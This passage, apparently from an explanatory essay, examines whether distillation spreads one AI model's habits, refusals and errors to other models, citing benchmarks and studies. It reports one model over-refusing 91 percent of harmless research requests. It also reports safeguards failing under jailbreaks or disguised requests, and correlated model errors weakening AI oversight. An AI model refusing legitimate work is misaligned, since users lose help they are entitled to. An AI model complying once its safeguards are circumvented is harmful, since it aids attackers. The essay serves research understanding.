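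| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | no | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | no | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | no | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | yes | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | no | 89% |
| GLM-5 | Z.AI | yes | 73% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | yes | 72% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Alibaba | yes | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | yes | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | no | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | yes | 1% |
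| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | no | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | no | 1% |

Most of the accused companies' models refused less often than Claude, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim. But refusal rates for models from developers outside the advisory also range from 1 to 100 percent, and OpenAI's small model refused only 11 percent of the time. Two of the models with the highest refusal rates come from xAI and Nvidia, which have both used other developers' models as teachers. Refusal rates seem to depend more on a developer's own safety work than on whether it used a rival's text.

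Kimi's perfect score doesn't show that it inherited Claude's caution. Kimi K2.6 also refused 91 percent of harmless research requests, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33 percent, according to the results page for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. Some of Kimi's refusals may have come from a hosting company's filter, because the test counted blocked replies as refusals.

All of Claude's refusals on the dangerous requests came from a filter outside the model. This helps explain why safeguards are hard to distill, since a blocked request leaves no answer for a student to train on. Training also moves a student only toward what the teacher's text contains, and the text the accused companies collected would have contained very few refusals because their prompts mostly concerned work that Claude would seldom refuse.

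DeepSeek's smaller models may be an example of this within one company. DeepSeek gave R1 a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which it had trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that no such stage is documented for the small models distilled from R1. Unless DeepSeek left that stage out of its published account, the small models learned R1's caution only as far as it appeared in R1's answers.

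Government tests suggest that the accused companies' models often refuse when a request is openly malicious but help when it isn't. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

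In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). NIST reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for US models. *Security Stress Test* found that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but its safeguards failed almost every time when they disguised the requests.

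These comparisons partly measure the difference between open and closed models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while the US models had their companies' external filters switched on for the safeguard tests. An open model has no such filter unless whoever runs it adds one, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. Meta's Llama, also an open model, would have the same disadvantage whatever its training data.

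Filters may also keep some dangerous skills from passing to students. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks because Anthropic blocks the most advanced requests, which would have kept Claude's answers to them out of the training data. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploit building, while leading US models with their outside filters switched off averaged 76 percent. This does not seem to be a general effect of distillation, because GLM-5.2 is less far behind in cyber skills than it is overall. CAISI found that its cyber skills matched those of a US model from roughly February 2026, and its overall ability matched one from roughly December 2025.

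Anthropic is therefore probably right that its safeguards don't pass to students, but it is too pessimistic to assume that the students end up with no protections. Developers can add their own, and several of the accused companies have added some. If a developer adds few, the student keeps much of the teacher's style and some of its skills, but not its caution. Two such models could sound alike but differ greatly in what they would help a criminal do.

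### What weakens the inheritance

A student that learns from several teachers is influenced less by each one. In the lighthouse example, suppose a second teacher chooses Silas 80 percent of the time, Thomas 10 percent, and Elias and Maren 5 percent each. If both students learn from an equal mix of the two teachers, their chance of agreeing is about 37 percent, compared with 66 percent when both learn from the first teacher alone. If each student learns from a different teacher, the chance is about 9 percent, half of what it was before any training.

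Developers who all use the same mix of teachers would still become more alike, as the 37 percent shows. Mixing helps only if the teachers differ. If the second teacher had learned from the first, it would probably favor Elias too. Variety among teachers may also improve quality, since van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that a model is more fragile when its synthetic data comes from a few sources instead of many.

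Filtering removes only what a developer knows how to look for. A program can delete wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a word search can delete a rival's name, but neither will remove a habit of using lists. Removing most examples of a habit might still be enough, because Fortier and colleagues' model learned an unusual metaphor only after several repetitions.

Hidden traits are harder to filter out, though a few tokens can carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens in a typical training example carried about 70 percent of the measurable difference between a biased teacher and a neutral one. Leaving such tokens out of the loss weakens the transfer, but to find them, a developer has to compare versions of the teacher with and without the trait. A company that distills a rival's closed model has only one version and may not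 know which trait to look for.

Later reinforcement learning can replace inherited behavior, but mainly where that behavior affects the reward. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, two answers that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities. If a developer rewards its model only for correct mathematics and working code, the model may find better methods than its teacher's, but the reward does not discourage it from calling lighthouse keepers Elias. Training on mathematics might change such habits by accident, though not in any particular direction.

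A developer that wants to remove a particular habit can reward responses that lack it, just as a separate safety stage can teach refusals that the teacher's text lacked. This takes effort, so companies will probably focus on problems that customers or regulators notice, such as a model that gives a competitor's name as its own. If a rival's model scores the responses, reinforcement learning could strengthen the rival's influence instead of weakening it.

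## How alike models are, and whether the likeness follows distillation

If students take on their teachers' habits, models that learned from the same teacher should be more alike than models that didn't. Researchers have compared models' answers to open-ended requests, their one-word choices, their use of tools, and their values. They have found a great deal of likeness, but most of these comparisons can't show whether it comes from a shared teacher or from shared human text. The comparison of tool use comes closest to identifying a particular teacher.

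### Answers to open-ended requests

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a short story. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of variety.

To compare two answers, the team used an OpenAI program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is

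cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have almost nothing in common. For 79 percent of requests, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, both models produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". We would expect this if DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4o's answers. But DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher, 0.82, with a Qwen model from Alibaba, and the GPT and Qwen models tended to be similar even to models outside their own families. We would see that pattern if many models had trained on GPT and Qwen answers, but also if those answers were simply typical. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause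 open and mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possibilities.

Developers who distill from several models to keep variety will gain very little of it from a third or fourth teacher if the leading models already give similar answers, even if none of the teachers learned from another.

### How much of the similarity comes from the request

To judge whether a similarity of 0.8 is high, we need to know what an ordinary score would be. *Artificial Hivemind* compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, whoever wrote them.

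They therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models and sorted them by idea in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 read the text. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8.

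In the original study, 61 percent of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as many, so part of the effect remains, but it is mainly evidence that each model repeats itself. The lowest average score between two different models, 0.71, is no higher than the typical score for two different ideas.

The original study also compared different models directly. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. The number would be one if no model's answers resembled another's, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if nothing in the answers indicated which model wrote them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but are still partly distinguishable. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 people.

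The river metaphor appeared in 90.2 percent of the original answers about time, and in 80.5 percent when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

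### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings because they can make different ideas look alike. The October 2026 version covers 105 models from more than 20 developers. Each model answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", usually eight times per prompt. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word, ignoring plurals and variant spellings.

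In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of all answers. Oak accounted for 95 percent of the trees, hammer for 95 percent of the tools and rose for 92 percent of the flowers. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

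Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it is given what the other models answered:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (n(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here n(a) is the number of times other models gave answer a, N is their total number of answers in that category, and V is the number of different answers in it. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, in bits, and each extra bit means its answers are half as common among the other models.

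Suppose the other models gave 800 answers to the tree prompt, 760 of them oak, and there were ten different trees in all. Oak then scores 0.09 bits, a tree the others named eight times scores 6.5, and a tree none of them named scores 9.7. The models' overall scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

People's answers vary much more. Parikh compared the models with a survey in which US undergraduates, around 2004, listed examples of 20 of the same categories. On average, 36 percent of the students gave the most common first answer, while the most common model answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' responses. Oak was the first tree listed by 31 percent of the students. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14 percent of them, but it made up 3 of 828 model answers. The comparison is loose, because the students wrote lists and the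 models gave single words. But a more varied group of people would probably have given a wider spread of answers than the students did.

Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain the result either. Parikh calculated that choosing among the models' answers in proportion to how common each word is would produce their most frequent answer 12 percent of the time, but the models gave it 63 percent of the time. If these answers come from shared human text, training must also strengthen some of them far beyond their frequency in that text.

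### Fine-tuning and the word "serendipity"

To find out when this happens, Parikh ran the census on saved versions of open models from each stage of training. The table gives their average surprise in bits, measured against the same 105 models.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
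| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning was the largest step toward the shared answers in all three. Part of the drop comes from the models learning to answer questions at all. Parikh looked at the probabilities directly and found that the base models already ranked the shared favorite first among the leading candidates in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share. This supports Fortier and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning brings out preferences a base model already has.

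"Serendipity" is a possible exception. The larger Olmo base model never chose it in 199 answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common choice, at 14 percent, and later training stages reduced that share to 7 and then 2 percent. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in some of those a simulated tool picks random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often.

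A model wrote that tool's output, so one model's favorite word may have reached Olmo through synthetic data. This would be distillation of an arbitrary habit, which is what we would expect models with a shared teacher to pick up. Parikh calls it a correlation. The tool returned the word only 21 times, and the two smaller models in the table never chose it in 50 tries at any stage. A direct test would train the same base model with and without the examples in which the tool returned the word.

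### Why similar averages don't show who copied whom

The 53 models from leading US developers averaged 1.54 bits in the census, and the 27 from Chinese developers averaged 1.59. The closeness of these averages can't show that Chinese developers copied American models.

The score measures how common a model's answers are among all the other models, but doesn't record which models it matches. Two models could both average 1.5 bits and still give different answers every time they don't choose the favorite. The score also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether anyone did. Two companies' models could have the same average because one company copied the other or because both learned the same favorites from the web.

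Post-training may matter more than country of origin. The small open models averaged 2.33 bits, and the models that hobbyists and small groups had tuned for particular personalities averaged 2.50. The most conventional models were mostly heavily trained assistants from large companies. A US company and a Chinese company that both do extensive post-training could get similar scores without sharing any data.

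Individual scores don't match the accusations of distillation very well either. US agencies name DeepSeek as a distiller, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, making it the third most unusual of the 105 models. An earlier version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, scored 1.61. Both descend from the same base model, so the difference comes from later training. DeepSeek had trained the earlier version on text from its own reasoning model, R1, and the later version also builds on training with synthetic reasoning. Evidently, a model trained on synthetic data can be either conventional or unusual.

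Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1.35, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The match is consistent with distillation from Claude, but it is weak evidence for it, because dozens of models score close to 1.35.

Rare answers would be better evidence, so Parikh looked for pairs of models that shared more of them than expected, given how often each model avoids the favorite and how rare its alternatives tend to be. None of the 5,460 pairs stood out. With only 96 prompts, though, two models have few chances to share a rare answer, so this doesn't rule out a link between a particular teacher and student.

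The test did work for groups, as models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than these tendencies predict. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar other model was a relative, compared with an expected 43 or so. A longer list of prompts might therefore reveal teacher and student models at different companies.

Even a firm, unusual preference shared by two models can be weak evidence, on its own, that one learned from the other. Asked to name a fruit, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both said mango in eight tries out of eight, while most models say apple. But mango is the most common second choice across all the models, so two developers could easily have arrived at it separately.

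### Tool use by customer-service agents

A model's work as an agent provides a longer record of its habits than a single word does. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from eight developers on customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or exchanging a purchase. The models talked to a simulated customer and called tools, which are functions that look up or change records.

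Some tool calls reveal nothing about a model's habits because the task requires them. To cancel a reservation, every model has to call the cancellation tool. The researchers therefore separated required tools from optional ones. If T(M) is the set of tools that model M used on a task, then among the models that completed it,

required = ⋂ T(M)  and  optional = ⋃ T(M) − ⋂ T(M)

A tool is required if every successful model used it and optional if only some did. Suppose three models succeed, the first using tools A and B, the second A, B and C, and the third A and D. Tool A is required, and B, C and D are optional. The first two models both use B and skip D but differ on C, so they agree on two of the three optional tools.

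The overall score averages this agreement with two other measures. One compares the order of tool calls, for example whether a model checks a record after changing it. The other compares how a model feeds one tool's output into the next. Another model separately rates similarity in wording from 1 to 5. The table shows how close some of the models came to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode on.

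| Model | Overall | Optional tools | Order of calls | Reuse of outputs | Wording (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 83.0% | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.7% | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6% | 78.3% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 3.05 |
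| Kimi-K2 | 77.9% | 70.2% | 73.3% | 90.4% | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 2.87 |

Kimi-K2 (thinking), from Moonshot, was almost as similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 was. In one exchange task, Kimi and Claude both began by looking up the customer by email. GPT-5 searched by name and zip code instead, and also completed the task. Kimi and Claude also both greeted good news with words like "Excellent!" and "Perfect!". These similarities fit Anthropic's claim that Moonshot used millions of exchanges with Claude to collect examples of tool use, among other skills.

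To check that their score can detect distillation, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing such tasks. They then measured the fine-tuned model's similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training.

| Measure | Change toward Claude (the teacher) | Change toward DeepSeek R1 (the control) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tool-use score | +0.13 | −0.05 |
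| Agreement on optional tools | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Order of calls | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Reuse of outputs | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Wording (1–5) | +1.36 | +0.81 |

The student's overall similarity score rose for the teacher and fell for the control model, as expected if the score detects a particular teacher's influence. A simpler score, based on tool sequences, rose by about the same amount for both models, so it could not have identified the teacher. The experiment is good evidence that a small number of transcripts can make a student's habits more like its teacher's.

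The experiment supports the conclusion about Kimi less strongly. Most of the student's gain came from how it reused outputs, and on that measure it also moved toward the control. The student's agreement with Claude on optional tools, where Kimi stood out most, rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. A developer with millions of exchanges might get a much larger effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the only reference model in the main comparison. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, the team added GPT-5 as a second reference, and every model they tested was closer to Claude than to GPT-5. The gap was 5.8 points for Kimi-K2 (thinking), 7.7 for DeepSeek R1 and 3.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because many developers trained on Claude's text, or because GPT-5 behaves unusually.

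The result also depends on whether the models succeeded at the task. When both models succeeded, Kimi agreed with Claude on 66 percent of optional tools and with GPT-5 on only 14 percent. When both failed, Kimi agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (39 percent) than with Claude (36 percent), though the order of its calls was still closer to Claude's. Whether Kimi fails in the same way as Claude matters more to a user than whether both start with an email address, and the study's evidence on this is mixed.

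All the tasks come from three areas of English-language customer service: airlines, retail and telecoms. We don't know whether the same models would behave alike when writing code. The software that runs an agent may also matter as much as its training. In a small trial of 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude in a framework that instructed them to combine actions and use efficient tools. Their agreement on optional tools rose from 0.21 to 0.76, with no change to either model. Two companies that deploy different models with similar instructions could therefore get similar behavior for reasons unrelated to training data.

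### Shared values

A monoculture in the full sense would include values, which are harder to measure than words or tool calls. One common method is to force a choice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), asks models to choose between two people, two companies or two countries. The questions include which of the two the model trusts more and whose growing influence it would welcome. The researchers ask about every pair in both orders and fit a score s to each option so that

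P(A chosen over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model should choose A about 73 percent of the time. This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns thousands of separate choices into a single ranking.

The dashboard covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. According to Parikh's summary, the models rank the world nearly identically. If so, the agreement spans competing companies and two countries with very different governments. Distillation could cause it, but so could shared training text. A model trained mostly on bad news about a politician will probably rank that politician low, whoever built it.

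Models also seem to share some priorities when they give advice. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash on everyday dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. When values conflicted, all three models favored exploration and personal growth most often, and benevolence and connection with others least often. The study doesn't show where this preference comes from, because it covers only three models and none is known to be another's teacher.

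Forced choices have several weaknesses. A model that would otherwise decline to choose has to pick someone or be left out of the count, and a ranking can't show that its preferences are weak. A model may also favor whichever option comes first. Asking in both orders cancels this out on average, but a model that chose by position then looks indifferent between the options.

The choices also depend on the setting. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models the same 18 dilemmas in two languages, and each model changed its preferred answer on two to six of them. The order among the Anthropic models it compared still stayed the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the context in which a model works affects its preferences much more than rewording the question does. Models' rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but how much of one outcome a model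 would trade for another changed by large factors. Two models with the same ranking in a test could therefore make different trade-offs in actual use.

A test with more models found more variety. *The Economist* gave 25 of them the World Values Survey, a questionnaire researchers have used to compare moral beliefs across countries. *AI Worldviews*, an investor's blog post about the results, describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as near-twins, and Gemini and Qwen models as neighbors. The similarity between GPT-4o and R1 seems to support the distillation explanation, since DeepSeek allegedly distilled OpenAI's models. But R1 and the later DeepSeek V4 Flash were far apart, so if DeepSeek's models did take on GPT-4o's outlook, they didn't keep it for long.

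### Habits that tell models apart

Models often disagree in tests designed to find disagreement. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a model to favor one reasonable value over another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. The model has to choose between doing what the user asks and being accurate.

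The team collected answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude Opus 4 scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored each value. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly, and on more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially. Models can therefore share favorite words and still handle a conflict between values differently. The team designed the requests to be difficult, so these counts don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

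The differences mostly followed the developer. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok to efficiency. Musk has said that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, which could help explain why Grok shares their priority. But one shared priority is weak evidence of that, especially since the study included only one Grok model and found more mixed patterns for values such as business effectiveness and social equity. Sharing a developer didn't guarantee agreement either, since several Claude models disagreed with each other on thousands of requests, as did several OpenAI models.

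Differences can persist in very short answers too. Parikh cites work that identifies a model's family from single-token answers to trivial prompts. This is compatible with the census, because two models can both say "oak" nearly every time and still differ reliably in how often they say "maple".

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that an independent tracker of AI safety risks also found large differences between leading models when they act on their own, with openly released models doing worst. One-word answers can't reveal these differences, so two models could look equally conventional in the census and still differ in how safely they act.

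## What shared behavior costs, and which rules would change it

Chatbots do little harm if they all pick the oak when someone asks for a tree. Shared mistakes do more harm, because people ask several models the same question, or have one model check another's work, expecting the models to make different mistakes.

### Three models that each miss 10 percent of faults

Suppose a company has three models inspect its software, and each misses 10 percent of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

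Now suppose that on a share ρ of the faults the three models behave as one, so that they all catch the fault or all miss it, while on the rest they err independently. Each model still misses a share p = 0.1. The chance that all three miss a fault is

P(all miss) = ρp + (1 − ρ)p³

In this setup, ρ is also the correlation between any two models' errors.

| Error correlation | Faults all three miss | Compared with independent models |
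|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | the same |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11 times as many |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 21 times as many |
| 0.56 | 5.6% | 56 times as many |
| 1 | 10% | 100 times as many |

The second and third models still help in every row but the last, though much less than their buyer probably expects. The totals depend on how the shared failures are distributed. If the faults varied smoothly in difficulty (following a beta distribution), a correlation of 0.56 would leave 4.5 percent undetected instead of 5.6 percent.

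### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent from guessing.

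Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how often other models' wrong answers to a question coincided. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than expected. Part of that excess may arise because some questions are hard for every model.

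They also found that models with similar answers to open-ended requests, the kind of likeness *Artificial Hivemind* measured, are not especially likely to fail together. The excess of shared errors was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A measure based on file compression predicted shared errors better. If two models' texts follow similar patterns, a compression program can store both in little more space than one. After a correction for how often each character appears, the excess of shared errors was 48 percent smaller for the pairs least alike on this measure than for the pairs most alike.

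When two models both get a question wrong, their accuracy can matter more than whether the same company built them in determining how often they give the same wrong answer. On HELM, this agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The reverse was true on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where a shared company added 6.6 points and accuracy added 5.

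Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Coincidence seems unlikely, and possible explanations include distillation, a shared base model, or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, scored the similarity of 130 models with a formula that corrects for accuracy:

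κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, weighted by the probability each gives to every option, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree about 65 percent of the time if they were independent. If they agree 80 percent of the time, κ is 0.42.

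Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so a company's distillation of its own models couldn't explain the result. Distillation of another company's models still might, because it could make different companies' models both more accurate and more alike.

The same team found two other drawbacks of similarity. All nine models that graded others' answers favored models similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. One large Alibaba model judged a small Alibaba model right 71 percent of the time and a Meta model right 67 percent, though the Meta model was more accurate. The team also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when their mistakes had differed from the weaker models' mistakes. If distillation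 makes models more alike, they may have less to learn from each other.

### Newer models and different developers

Models released in 2026 share mistakes too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 98 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

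To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues convert n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, the three models provide as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers (0.42 on average) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40), so same-developer pairs did not account for the result. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that a checker from another model family was no more independent than one from the same family. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models erred on the same numerical estimates, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

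Some shared errors are serious. When *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on difficult cases, six chose the same surgical option for a patient who needed conservative care. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since weak models can also outvote a strong one.

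Errors in the answer key can make models look more alike than they are. If 4 percent of the answers in the key for Hossain and colleagues' test were wrong and the models' real mistakes were independent, models that scored 92 percent would have an apparent error correlation of about 0.43. The team checked the effect of random errors in the key only on weaker models, whose own mistakes far outnumber those in the key. Grading can also change the measured correlation. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the correlation across six labs' models fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after a provisional re-scoring.

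The correlation between models' errors also varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. But on 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors correlated at only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

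These studies are good evidence that buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee independent checks, but weak evidence about distillation, because none of them compares pairs of models that share a teacher with otherwise similar pairs that don't.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

A shared model can do harm even if it is better than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple job market. Two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

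Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60 percent. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed number, here 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

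| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But once both use it, each gets 61.8, down from 62.1, because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list. A separate ranking would give that firm a new chance to spot a good candidate the algorithm had ranked too low.

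Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of human accuracy, a more accurate algorithm with this effect exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be worth more on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when the rival that chose before it was less accurate.

The proof starts with an algorithm just good enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and its own human ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the total value of their hires therefore equals the value of a first hire made by human ranking plus that of a second hire made by human ranking after the algorithm has taken its top candidate. If both firms use their own rankings, the total is higher, because the firm that hires second follows a less accurate rival and has better candidates left. If the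 algorithm is slightly better, both firms strictly prefer it, but the total is still lower than if both had used their own rankings.

The loss may be small. It is about half a percent in the example, and a much better algorithm would turn it into a gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

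But an average can hide people whom every decision-maker fails. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide how often this happens by the rate that independent decisions would produce, so a score of 1 means no excess. The three fault-finding models would score 56 at a correlation of 0.56.

In one set of experiments, classifiers trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. Building classifiers on a shared pretrained model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on the pretrained model CLIP failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, perhaps because CLIP's broader data kept them from learning the quirks of a small dataset.

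Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of language models, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job.

### Human writing and ideas

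People who write with the same model may also become more alike. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people to write short stories or propose scientific hypotheses, with or without a model. Using the model generally improved quality but made the collection of answers less varied. If a share x of people use it, the average difference between two answers is

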